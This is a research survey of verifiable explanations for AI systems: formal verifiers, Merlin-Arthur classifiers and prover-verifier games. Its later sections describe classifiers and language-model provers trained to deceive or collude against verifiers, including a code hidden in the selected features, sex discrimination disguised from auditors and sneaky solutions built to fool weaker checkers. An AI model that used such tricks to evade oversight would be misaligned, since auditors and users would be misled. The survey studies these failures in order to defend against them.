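In the logician's sense, an exact verifier is both sound and complete, given enough time. A verifier that relies on bounds like these is sound but incomplete, because it never certifies a false reason but fails to certify some true ones. In the terminology of interactive proofs, its soundness error is zero, whoever proposes the reason, but its completeness error may be large. In practice, incompleteness makes explanations longer, because they must keep every feature that the verifier cannot show to be irrelevant.

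### FAME and the exact solvers

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast verifier of this kind to drop many features at once. Checking each feature separately and then dropping all those that pass would be unsound. In the example with (1, 1, 1), a program could safely drop a alone or c alone, but dropping both leaves {b}, which is not sufficient.

FAME avoids this by adding up the most that each feature could reduce the correct class's lead. Suppose that class leads its closest rival by 10 points, and three pixels could reduce the lead by at most 2, 3 and 6. Any two of them can vary together without changing the result, but all three could reduce the lead by up to 11, which might reverse it. FAME lets as many pixels vary as it can while keeping the total below the lead, then calculates tighter bounds and repeats.

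Boumazouza and colleagues compared it with VeriX+, the leading tool for such explanations, which uses an exact solver. They tested four small networks on handwritten digits and traffic signs. The fully connected ones had two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The guarantees covered only changes of at most 0.05 per pixel for the digits and 0.01 for the signs, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find one.

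| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

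FAME was faster on all four networks, and about 25 times faster on the last. Its explanations were shorter on three, while VeriX+ alone gave shorter ones on the fully connected sign network. VeriX+ can produce longer explanations even though it uses an exact solver, because it guarantees only that no single remaining feature can be dropped. Dropping features in a different order might have led to a much smaller set.

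On a larger network for colour photographs, with two residual blocks, the exact solver ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. It freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving more than half the image in the explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues report that the full procedure freed only 241 pixels.

### Conditions that relate features to each other

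A sufficient reason fixes some features at their exact values, so it may cover very few inputs. In the three-input network, {x₁, x₃} covers only inputs with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. But the network outputs class 1 whenever x₁ + x₃ is at least 4, because h₂ is then always 0. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) look for such conditions, which they call space explanations. Their program first proves that the input it is explaining cannot belong to another class. It then uses Craig interpolation to extract from the proof a broader condition that still rules out every counterexample.

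For a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical features, the method took 0.04 seconds per patient and produced 51 inequalities on average. Removing every redundant inequality left about four, but took 17 seconds. For a digit recognition network with 200 hidden neurons, most versions of the method produced 209 inequalities and one produced more than 67,000. Attempts to remove every redundant inequality from any of these sets ran out of time.

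Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the method to networks of up to 14 layers with 50 neurons each. The earlier version timed out by the fourth layer. The new version can fix each neuron in the state it has for the given input, either zero or positive, and add those states to the explanation as conditions. This removes most of the case-splitting and keeps the result sound. But the formulas can take up megabytes, and people need pictures or other summaries to understand them.

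### Does trustworthy AI need such guarantees?

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call formal methods "the only viable alternative" for computing explanations in high-risk settings. Slack and colleagues made a strong case against heuristics where someone has a motive to deceive. But the viability of formal methods depends on the model.

Explanations with a logical guarantee work best on small models of tabular data. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that programs can find a sufficient reason quickly for decision trees, and that for large random forests they do so faster than Anchors, a popular heuristic method. Such programs can help even with decision trees, although anyone can read off the path that led to the answer. *No silver bullet* (2023) argues that these paths often contain superfluous conditions. A tree for "(a and b) or c" might test a, then b, then c. For the input (1, 0, 1), the path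 lists all three values, although c alone is sufficient.

Neural networks are much harder to explain this way. Finding an irreducible reason takes roughly one verifier query per feature, and each query may take exponential time. Finding the smallest reason can require exponentially many queries, as Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* But for a network that processes each feature separately and adds up the results, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues proved that the general difficulty returns once the network may combine features in groups of some fixed size. They restored efficiency by requiring either that few groups overlap or that the explanation meet a stricter test, which rejects some sufficient reasons.

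The guarantee also depends on which inputs it covers. FAME's explanations for traffic signs cover changes of at most 0.01 in each pixel's brightness, so they don't apply to the same sign in different weather. If the permitted changes are too small to alter the label, the explanation contains no features. A guarantee that covers all inputs includes impossible ones, a problem that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list as open. For example, when race and the meaningless feature both point to "high risk" for a defendant, the two together are a sufficient reason for the disguised classifier's prediction, but neither is enough alone. But the meaningless feature affects only artificial records, so the explanation includes a feature that plays no part in predictions about real people.

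Even a sound and irreducible explanation may be of little use. A list of 225 out of 784 pixels guarantees the label "7" under small changes, but doesn't show a person how the network recognizes a 7. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that explanations can exceed what people can take in. One remedy is to let the prediction change for a small share of the possible inputs, which allows shorter explanations but makes them even harder to compute exactly. Merlin-Arthur classifiers, trained against a deceptive feature selector, offer a statistical guarantee that takes less computation.

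A bank has little excuse for relying on LIME or SHAP to explain a loan model with a dozen meaningful features when it could prove the reasons it gives. For large image networks, however, requiring a proof currently rules out most explanations that a person could use.

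## Classifiers trained against a deceptive feature selector

Designers can build a classifier whose only input is the explanation, instead of proving an explanation after the fact. Lei and colleagues proposed this in 2016. In their system, a selector picks the features and the classifier predicts the class from those alone. Jethani and colleagues later studied systems of this kind. This design seems to guarantee faithfulness, since the classifier cannot use anything the selector left out, and high accuracy seems to show that the selected features are informative.

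### How the selector and the classifier can cheat

Yu and colleagues noticed that the two networks can reach high accuracy with features that carry no information about the class. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with photographs of boats and islands, in which sea and sky appear equally often in both classes. The selector sees the whole photograph and shows the classifier the sea if there is a boat and the sky if there is an island. The classifier learns to infer the class from the selector's choice and gets every photograph right. A person who reads the explanations would conclude that sea is evidence of a boat, although it is just as common in the island photographs.

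Wäldchen and colleagues trained a cooperating pair like this on images of five different handwritten digits. As they allowed the selector fewer pixels, those pixels on their own contained less information about the digit, but the classifier's error rate stayed low.

Yu and colleagues proposed giving the rest of the input to a second classifier and training the selector so that this classifier can do little better than guess. A selector that shows only the sea would fail, because the boat is still in the remainder. But Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a set of four film reviews on which the selector can pass this test and still cheat, by including the word "The" as an agreed signal that "good" or "bad" means its opposite.

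### Adding Morgana

Chang and colleagues introduced a second selector that tries to fool the classifier. Their analysis assumed that features occur independently of one another and gave no figures for networks that play imperfectly. Wäldchen and colleagues dropped both restrictions. They named their three programs after characters in the legend of King Arthur, following a type of interactive proof called a Merlin-Arthur protocol. Merlin is the honest prover and picks features that help the classifier, Arthur, find the correct class. Morgana is the dishonest prover and picks features from the same input that lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur is the verifier and may answer "Don't know". The code of sea and sky then breaks down in four steps:

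1. Morgana takes a photograph of a boat and shows Arthur the sky. Arthur answers "island".
2. Training penalises this mistake, so Arthur learns to answer "Don't know" when it sees only sea or sky.
3. Arthur has no information about who picked a feature, so it now gives the same answer when Merlin shows the sea or the sky.
4. Merlin can restore Arthur's accuracy only by showing features that Morgana cannot find in the other class, such as the boat itself.

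The completeness error, ε_c, is the probability that Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's feature. The soundness error, ε_s, is the probability that Arthur names the wrong class from Morgana's feature. Each is measured on the class where it is higher. Answering "Don't know" counts as a failure for completeness but not for soundness.

The training loss has one term for each prover. Let A_c be the probability that Arthur gives to the correct class and A_0 the probability that it gives to "Don't know". Then

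- L_Merlin = −log A_c, calculated on Merlin's feature;
- L_Morgana = −log (A_c + A_0), calculated on Morgana's feature;
- L = (1 − γ) · L_Merlin + γ · L_Morgana.

Arthur learns to reduce L, Merlin to reduce L_Merlin and Morgana to increase L_Morgana. Suppose Arthur gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on Merlin's feature. On Morgana's feature, Arthur gives 0.1 to the correct class, 0.6 to "Don't know" and 0.3 to the wrong class. With natural logarithms, L_Merlin is 0.22 and L_Morgana is 0.36. If γ, the weight on L_Morgana, is 0.75, L is 0.32. If Arthur always answered "Don't know", L_Morgana would be zero but L_Merlin would grow without limit. Wäldchen and colleagues generally set γ above 0.5 to favour soundness.

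Both provers may show only a fixed number of pixels. In some experiments they are neural networks that learn to produce masks, and in others they are search procedures that start over on each image. Three programs with conflicting goals may never settle into a stable state, but the guarantee doesn't require them to, because anyone can stop the training and measure the two error rates on test data. By contrast, Anil and colleagues assumed in an earlier analysis that perfect strategies exist and that training can find them.

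### What the error rates guarantee

The guarantee concerns the average precision of Merlin's features. Pick an input at random and note the feature that Merlin selects from it. Then pick a second input at random from all those that contain this feature. The average precision is the probability that both inputs belong to the same class. It is 0.5 for the code of sea and sky, and 1 if each of Merlin's features occurs in only one class. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that

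average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B].

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, describes the data, and the relative success rate, α, describes how strong Morgana is compared with Merlin.

Suppose the completeness error is 0.05, the soundness error is 0.02, the classes are balanced and the provers are equally strong, so that B and α are both 1. If κ is also 1, the bound is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02/0.97, or about 0.93. If κ is 10, it is 1 − 0.05 − 0.2/1.15, or about 0.78.

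The case where κ is 1 shows why the theorem works. At least 95% of the boat photographs contain a feature that Merlin can use to get Arthur to recognise a boat. At most 2% of the island photographs contain one, because a perfect Morgana would use it to fool Arthur. So at least 95 out of 97 photographs with such a feature, or about 98%, show boats. The bound then subtracts another 5 percentage points for the inputs on which Merlin fails, since the features he selects there may be worthless.

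The precision also gives a lower limit on how much information the features carry about the class. With two balanced classes, the most they can carry is one bit. A precision of 0.93 guarantees at least 0.63 bits on average, while a precision of 0.78 guarantees only 0.23 bits.

However, an average is weak evidence about any one explanation. A lower bound of 0.93 on average precision guarantees that at least 65% of Merlin's features have a precision of 0.8 or more, but a bound of 0.78 doesn't guarantee that any do. This is a weakness if a rejected applicant wants to know whether the reason given in their own case is real.

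### Fish and fruit

The argument about boats treats Merlin's features as a group. A group can be informative even if none of its members is, and κ measures how far the data allow this. Wäldchen and colleagues demonstrate it with 14 pictures in two classes:

- The first class has six pictures with one fish each, and one picture with six pieces of fruit.
- The second class has six pictures with one piece of fruit each, and one picture with all six fish.

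Each fish and each piece of fruit appears in exactly two pictures, one from each class, so seeing a particular one doesn't help identify the class. But Merlin can show Arthur a fish when the picture is in the first class and a piece of fruit when it is in the second, and Arthur can answer accordingly. This strategy fails only on the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones where Morgana can fool Arthur. Both error rates are therefore 1/7, while the average precision is 0.5.

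In this example κ is 6, because the fish are spread over six pictures in one class and concentrated in a single picture in the other. The theorem then guarantees a precision of only 0.36, which is correct but too low to be useful. Assuming that κ is 1 would give a false guarantee of 0.71. With 99 fish and 99 pieces of fruit, the features would still be uninformative, even though both error rates would be only 1%.

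There is no general way to measure κ for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that κ cannot exceed the number of different features in one input, but this limit is too high to be useful. A 28 × 28 pixel image contains several hundred patches of a given size and shape, and with the error rates above, the guarantee falls below 0.5 once κ reaches about 39. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, the limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

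### A Morgana as strong as Merlin

A low soundness error may mean that Arthur is hard to fool, or only that Morgana is bad at fooling it. The relative success rate, α, corrects for this. Among inputs that contain one of the features with which Merlin succeeds, it compares how often Morgana fools Arthur on inputs from the wrong class with how often Merlin convinces Arthur on inputs from the right class. Morgana only needs to find these features about as often as Merlin does. If it succeeds only a tenth as often, α is 0.1, and the bound falls from 0.93 to 0.78 even when κ is 1.

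Two provers that use the same search method can still differ in strength. Suppose each image in one class has only a few non-zero pixels, whose values add up to the same total in every image. For each of these images, the other class has one that contains the same pixels among many others. Arthur accepts any set of pixels with the right size and total as evidence for the first class. Merlin only has to show all the non-zero pixels, but Morgana has to find such a set among the many pixels of a second-class image, which is an NP-hard problem. Arthur would be right every time with Merlin's help, and Morgana would hardly ever fool him, but the features would be uninformative, since they appear in both classes.

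Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the law could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, for instance in hiring. The classifier's past decisions would serve as the correct classes, and an auditor would test soundness with their own Morgana. If Arthur passed, the auditor could inspect Merlin's features for sex, race or anything closely related to them. But as they acknowledge, this works only if the auditor's Morgana has as much computing power as the company's Merlin. A company with a far better search than its auditor's could pass with uninformative features.

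This is less of a problem for small tables, because Morgana can try every selection of columns. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven columns out of 14. An exhaustive search is impossible for photographs.

### Hiding sex discrimination in census data

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a dishonest company could hide discrimination from such an audit. They trained Merlin and Arthur on US census records to accept men and reject women. Merlin could show Arthur only one column of each record, and the researchers added a penalty, β, for showing the column "sex".

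| Weight on soundness (γ) | Penalty for showing "sex" (β) | What Merlin showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sex | Arthur discriminated successfully |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Arthur discriminated successfully, but Morgana could fool it |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex | Arthur discriminated successfully |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other columns | Arthur's accuracy fell to 0.45 |

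In the second row, Merlin and Arthur used the same trick as with the sea and the sky. Every record has an entry for education and one for working hours, so Merlin could signal the person's sex to Arthur by choosing which column to show. Morgana can reverse the code by showing a man's working hours. Once the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin had to reveal "sex" or give up accuracy.

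An accuracy of 0.45 doesn't by itself establish that the discrimination stopped. Wäldchen and colleagues describe the figure as close to chance and draw that conclusion, but accuracy here counts "Don't know" as a failure, so Arthur could in principle have sorted 45% of the people correctly by sex and abstained on the rest.

The same manipulation worked against ordinary attribution methods. For each of six popular methods, the researchers trained a network to classify people by sex while keeping that method's score for "sex" low. Every network reached about 98% accuracy, and none of the methods strongly highlighted the column. A network without access to "sex" reached only 75%. Merlin-Arthur classifiers also resist the trick that Slack and colleagues used against LIME and SHAP, because Arthur classifies parts of real records rather than artificial ones.

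The result depended on removing two columns, "marital status" and "relationship", that are strongly correlated with sex. When the researchers left them in and again set the penalty to 10, Merlin mostly showed "relationship", and Arthur reached an accuracy of 71% with high soundness. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the column is informative about sex: its values include "husband" and "wife". Morgana prevents Merlin from inventing a code but not from using a proxy that is already in the data. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether using such a column is discrimination.

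### Testing the bound on handwritten digits

Checking the theorem requires measuring the average precision directly, which is possible only if the same feature occurs in several inputs. Small groups of pixels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, meet this condition. Wäldchen and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish 2 from 4 and 6 from 9, then searched MNIST for other images that contained the pixels Merlin had selected. The pixels selected from one 4, for example, appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s.

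The bound stayed below the measured precision in every setting. It was close for large masks but much too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits when masks were that small. It was also too low when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana a search procedure. Merlin relied on what it had learned from the training images, whereas Morgana could search each test image directly.

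The researchers had assumed that κ and 1/α are not large, and they take these results, which cover two pairs of digits, as evidence for that assumption. They note that in a more complex dataset, a feature large enough to indicate the class will probably appear only once, so nobody can repeat the test on such data, where the guarantee would be most useful.

### Why a deceptive code may be hard to find

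A dataset may allow a code like the one with fish and fruit even if no one can find it. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, studied how hard it is for a colluding Merlin and Arthur to find the least informative features that still keep both error rates below given limits.

The proof takes a known hard problem, finding the k people in a network with the most friendships among them, and turns it into this one. Each person becomes an input outside the class. Each friendship becomes two inputs inside the class, which share two possible features. One feature occurs nowhere else, so its precision is 1. The other also occurs in the inputs for the two friends, so its precision is 1/2. The colluders want to use the second kind as often as possible, but every person involved is an input on which Morgana can fool Arthur, and the limit on the soundness error allows only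 k such inputs. Their best strategy is therefore to find the k people with the most friendships among them.

This makes the colluders' problem NP-hard. If a further conjecture about dense networks holds, no fast algorithm can even guarantee getting within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the greatest possible deception, where m is the number of available features. For m = 100 million, that factor is about 10, ignoring constants.

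Wäldchen warns that this doesn't yet rule out deception. Worst-case hardness results like this one show that no fast method works on every dataset, but a particular dataset may still be easy. For example, anyone can spot the code in the pictures of fish and fruit. A company that collects its own data might also plant a code it already knows.

### From pixels to concepts

Merlin-Arthur classifiers that work on pixels do badly on complicated photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) lets the provers choose among concepts instead. For photographs, the existing model CLIP first scores how well each of many words and phrases fits the image. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these scores, and Arthur names the class from the selection. For computer-generated scenes of simple objects, a different program supplies the concepts and the provers select 12.

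The table gives completeness and soundness in per cent. The last column is the accuracy of a standard network that sees the whole image.

| Dataset | Pixels: completeness / soundness | Concepts: completeness / soundness | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 15.3 / 96.3 | 83.3 / 99.99 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 35.1 / 99.7 | 67.0 / 99.9 | 76.0 |
| COCOLogic (photographs sorted by logical rules) | 42.6 / 97.7 | 75.4 / 97.9 | 65.8 |
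| CLEVR-Hans3 (generated scenes, 3 classes) | 96.6 / 99.99 | 98.9 / 100 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (generated scenes, 7 classes) | 97.6 / 99.9 | 97.9 / 100 | 98.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the pixel version has a soundness of 96.3% although it classifies only 15.3% of the images correctly with Merlin's help. A verifier can get this combination by answering "Don't know" most of the time. Using concepts raises completeness on all five datasets without reducing soundness. Part of the gain over the standard network on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic may come from CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images.

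Turan and colleagues did not calculate the bound on precision for any of these datasets. The theorem covers two classes, so they would have to compare each class with all the others combined, which would make the two classes very unequal in size. The exact same selection of concepts also rarely recurs across images, and neither κ nor α can in general be estimated from data. They treat the theory as motivation and describe their soundness scores as robustness against the particular Morgana they trained. They call explanations "faithful" when both error rates are low and the theorem's assumptions hold, but this describes how informative the concepts are, not how Arthur combines them or whether CLIP's score for "coffee" responds to coffee or to the mug.

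They also tested whether Morgana discourages shortcuts. In some versions of the generated scenes, an irrelevant detail such as the colour grey goes with one class in the training data but not in the test data. With three classes and no exceptions in training, their method scored 94.2% on the test data, slightly less than the 95.0% of a similar concept classifier without provers. When 1% of the training scenes broke the pattern, their method scored 97.1% and the other classifier 94.8%. Morgana seems to help Arthur learn from exceptions, but it can only show parts of the scenes it is given, so if grey always goes with one class, it has no grey object from another class to show.

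### Language models that answer from documents

Many companies use language models with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant documents and the model answers from them. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) train such a model as Arthur in *Bounding Hallucinations*. Merlin hides parts of the documents to make the correct answer as likely as possible, and Morgana hides parts to make a wrong answer as likely as possible. Arthur learns to answer correctly from the original documents and from Merlin's version, and to either answer correctly or refuse to answer when given Morgana's version.

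Parcalabescu, a co-author of the paper, gives an example in a company post also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*. A buyer found a defect 15 working days ago and has now reported it by signed letter. The contract requires written notice within ten working days. Merlin keeps the clause with the deadline, while Morgana hides it and leaves the clause requiring written notice. A model that doesn't check whether the deadline is missing answers that the notice is in time, because the letter meets the remaining condition.

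There are more than a trillion ways to hide sentences in a 40-sentence document, so the researchers hide one at a time and rank the sentences by how much the model's probabilities change. This ranking can be wrong when two sentences state the same deadline, because hiding either one alone changes little. According to Parcalabescu, though, the selections agree closely with those from an exhaustive search.

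Deiseroth and colleagues tested three small models on three sets of questions. On Morgana's documents, the training reduced the rate of wrong answers by 25 to 60 percentage points compared with the original models, and by 2 to 50 points compared with ordinary training on the same task. Accuracy on the original documents was about the same as with ordinary training.

They also calculate how much information about the answer must have come from the documents. To apply the two-class theorem, they treat the correct answer as one class and everything else as the other. With both error rates at 10%, their formula guarantees 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. But the formula leaves out κ and α, which amounts to setting both to 1. If κ were 3, the same error rates would guarantee only 0.07 bits, and if it were 10, the guaranteed precision would be below 0.5.

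If Morgana misses ways to fool Arthur, the measured soundness error is too low. The theorem then implies that the calculated guarantee is too high unless α is lowered to match. This contradicts Parcalabescu's argument that a weak Morgana only makes the guarantee too cautious.

The post also reports an August 2026 test on 100 legal questions about a German hydrogen pipeline. The case file had enough information to answer 78 of them, and all the models were instructed to say when it was insufficient. An internal model trained against Morgana recognised 20 of the 22 unanswerable questions, while the same model without that training recognised 11. Of four commercial models, three recognised 16 each and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 recognised 6. Each model answered each question only once, and all the questions came from one project.

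The model trained against Morgana gave 5 wrong verdicts in total, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.8, yet Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy. The model trained against Morgana must therefore have declined to answer at least ten of the 78 questions that could be answered from the file.

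## Training language models to write solutions that a weaker model can check

A Merlin-Arthur prover can only select parts of a given input, but a language model writes its own argument and can write a false one as fluently as a true one. Researchers have tried to make such arguments easier to check by training the model against a weaker verifier. Zhang and colleagues point out that the game between prover and verifier has mainly been used for training. Once training ends, people use the prover on its own and hope that its solutions have become easier to check.

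### A prover that always argues "yes"

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set up this game between two neural networks. Each problem has a yes-or-no answer. The prover sees the problem and sends one message, and the verifier then gives a probability to each answer. Training reduces two losses:

- for the verifier, −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer;
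- for the prover, −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes".

The two networks therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes", which should produce completeness, and oppose each other when it is "no", which should produce soundness.

Whether this works depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies, which for a network means fixing its weights. Suppose the input is a single bit that only the prover sees, and the prover claims that the bit is 1. It can send the message 0 only when the bit is 0, 1 only when the bit is 1, and 2 in either case. The message 1 therefore proves the claim, but 2 does not.

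If the verifier moves first, it can commit to accepting only the message 1. The prover's best reply is then to send 1 whenever the bit allows it, and neither kind of error occurs. If the prover moves first, it does better by hiding the answer, even when the answer is "yes". When its messages are informative, the verifier learns to read them and gives "yes" a probability of zero whenever the bit is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. Always sending 2 leaves the verifier guessing at 50%, so the prover loses only one bit per problem. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that nobody can tell what is true.

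They analysed eight versions of the game, which differ in who moves first and when the players learn the problem. They looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies that neither player has a reason to change.

| Order of moves | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier learns the problem before choosing a strategy (four versions) | The verifier can simply fix the right answer to that problem and ignore the prover |
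| Prover, then verifier, then problem | The prover sends uninformative messages |
| Both at once, then problem | A sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
| Verifier first, then prover and problem in either order (two versions) | Every equilibrium is sound and complete |

Verifier-first training takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to anticipate how the prover will respond to each change. Anil and colleagues therefore trained both networks together and tested afterwards whether the networks had reached a good equilibrium. For the single-bit problem, they proved that ordinary training reaches such an equilibrium if the verifier learns much faster than the prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) later generalised the game.

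High accuracy during training is weak evidence of a good equilibrium. The verifier may have learned to spot some quirk that distinguishes the prover's messages for true claims from those for false ones. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and then either kept training the prover or searched directly for the most convincing message for each problem.

In their harder task, each image is a grid of 10 × 10 pixels containing one blue or red plus sign. The prover argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image and relies on the prover to tell it where. The trained prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch, which the verifier rejected. The frozen verifier scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative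 prover scored 0 in both tests. Anil and colleagues label this score both precision and specificity, but it must be specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Both verifiers accepted every true claim, so neither could have had a precision of zero.

These are the best results from four training runs, taken at the most favourable moment because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout. Anil and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

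### Checkability for written solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, brought the game to language models at OpenAI. Their prover solves grade-school word problems. It chooses an answer and justifies it with a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. They define checkability by two conditions:

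- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover in the same family of models.

This definition of completeness is stricter than the usual one, because a prover that gets one problem in ten wrong is incomplete even if the verifier accepts all its correct solutions. The definition of soundness is weaker than usual, because it covers only provers of the same kind as the helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this limit to learn whether one system can trust another of a given size, design and training.

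A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known one. If two mistakes cancel out, the solution still counts as correct, and the training rewards the verifier for accepting it.

The researchers also prove a theorem about a game in which the verifier moves first. The prover plays both a helpful role, which calls for correct solutions, and a sneaky role, which calls for incorrect ones. Any solution that fits the role must receive more reward than any that does not, and among those that fit, a higher score from the verifier must bring more reward. Under these conditions, the players are in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. If the verifier accepted some incorrect solution, the sneaky prover would use it, and the verifier would have done better with a different rule.

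This argument assumes that the prover can be any fixed rule for assigning solutions to problems, so a sneaky prover never misses a weakness. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models can follow only some of these rules, that they produce text partly at random, and that training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

The theorem also doesn't require the verifier to be weak. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would satisfy both conditions by comparing final answers, and it would accept a nonsensical solution that ended in the right answer. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee readable solutions. For that, the verifier has to be too weak to find the answer but strong enough to check a clear argument for it.

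### Training in rounds

Kirchner and colleagues used two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In their main experiment, they used a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A single prover played both roles, depending on its instructions. In the sneaky role, it was told to include a subtle flaw that would change the answer. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to the collection and split it in half so that the two models never trained on the same problem.

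Each round had two phases, and both models started each round from their original state:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover practised both roles against this verifier by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely.

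The next verifier trained on the new sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round tended to fail in the next.

A solution's reward depends on how its verifier score compares with the average for several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so their relative scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Every solution below the average earns −1, whether or not its answer is correct. If the first solution is incorrect and the second correct, they earn −1.5 and 0.5 in the helpful role, and 1.5 and −0.5 in the sneaky role. In the sneaky role, an incorrect but unconvincing solution therefore earns less (−1) than a convincing correct one (−0.5), which breaks the theorem's first condition.

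A reward closer to the theory worked less well. It gave a fixed penalty to solutions that didn't fit the prover's role and the verifier's score to those that did. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky prover without checking the mathematics. Anil and colleagues had warned about such a "tell". To test for it, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to predict which role had written a solution. With the preferred reward, it was almost always right by the end of the first round but close to chance in the last. With the other reward, the two roles remained easy to tell apart.

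OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) uses a word problem to show how the sneaky solutions changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the round 3 solution is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

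Kirchner and colleagues found the same trend when they had GPT-4 rate short passages of the sneaky solutions. The worst passage in each solution still got a very low rating, but the average rating rose from round to round. By the later rounds, the errors were confined to a smaller part of the text.

### How hard the verifiers were to fool

To test soundness, the researchers trained new provers only to deceive, using three rewards. With two of the rewards, an attack counted as successful once 95% of the new prover's answers were wrong and its incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third reward depended only on the verifier's score, and an attack using it counted as successful once the new prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

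Attackers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. Larger verifiers were also harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

These results measure how much effort an attack takes, which is different from a soundness error. Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as "far from complete" and say that a fuller test would include the standard methods for breaking language models' safeguards. Self-proving models, by contrast, prove their answers to a fixed verifier that people design to be sound against every prover.

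Training went much the same way with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced inaccurate provers whose solutions were hard to follow. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father repeatedly introduced "useful notations" and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

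Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They can't rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases. An equally large verifier may also have been able to solve many of the problems without help, which would have given the prover little reason to write clearly.

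This complicates the plan of using small models as stand-ins for people. The researchers could change the verifier's size until training worked, but nobody can do that with human readers. If future models become much more capable than people, human readers could be like the verifier that was too small for training to work.

### Judging a solution in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover by rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. The solutions later became largely unintelligible. After about 8,000 training steps, they reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply.

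The researchers then asked 75 paid contractors to judge solutions from this prover, the original model and the helpful provers of successive rounds. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Half of the solutions they saw from each model were correct. The analysis covers 15,983 judgments and leaves out four people who did no better than chance.

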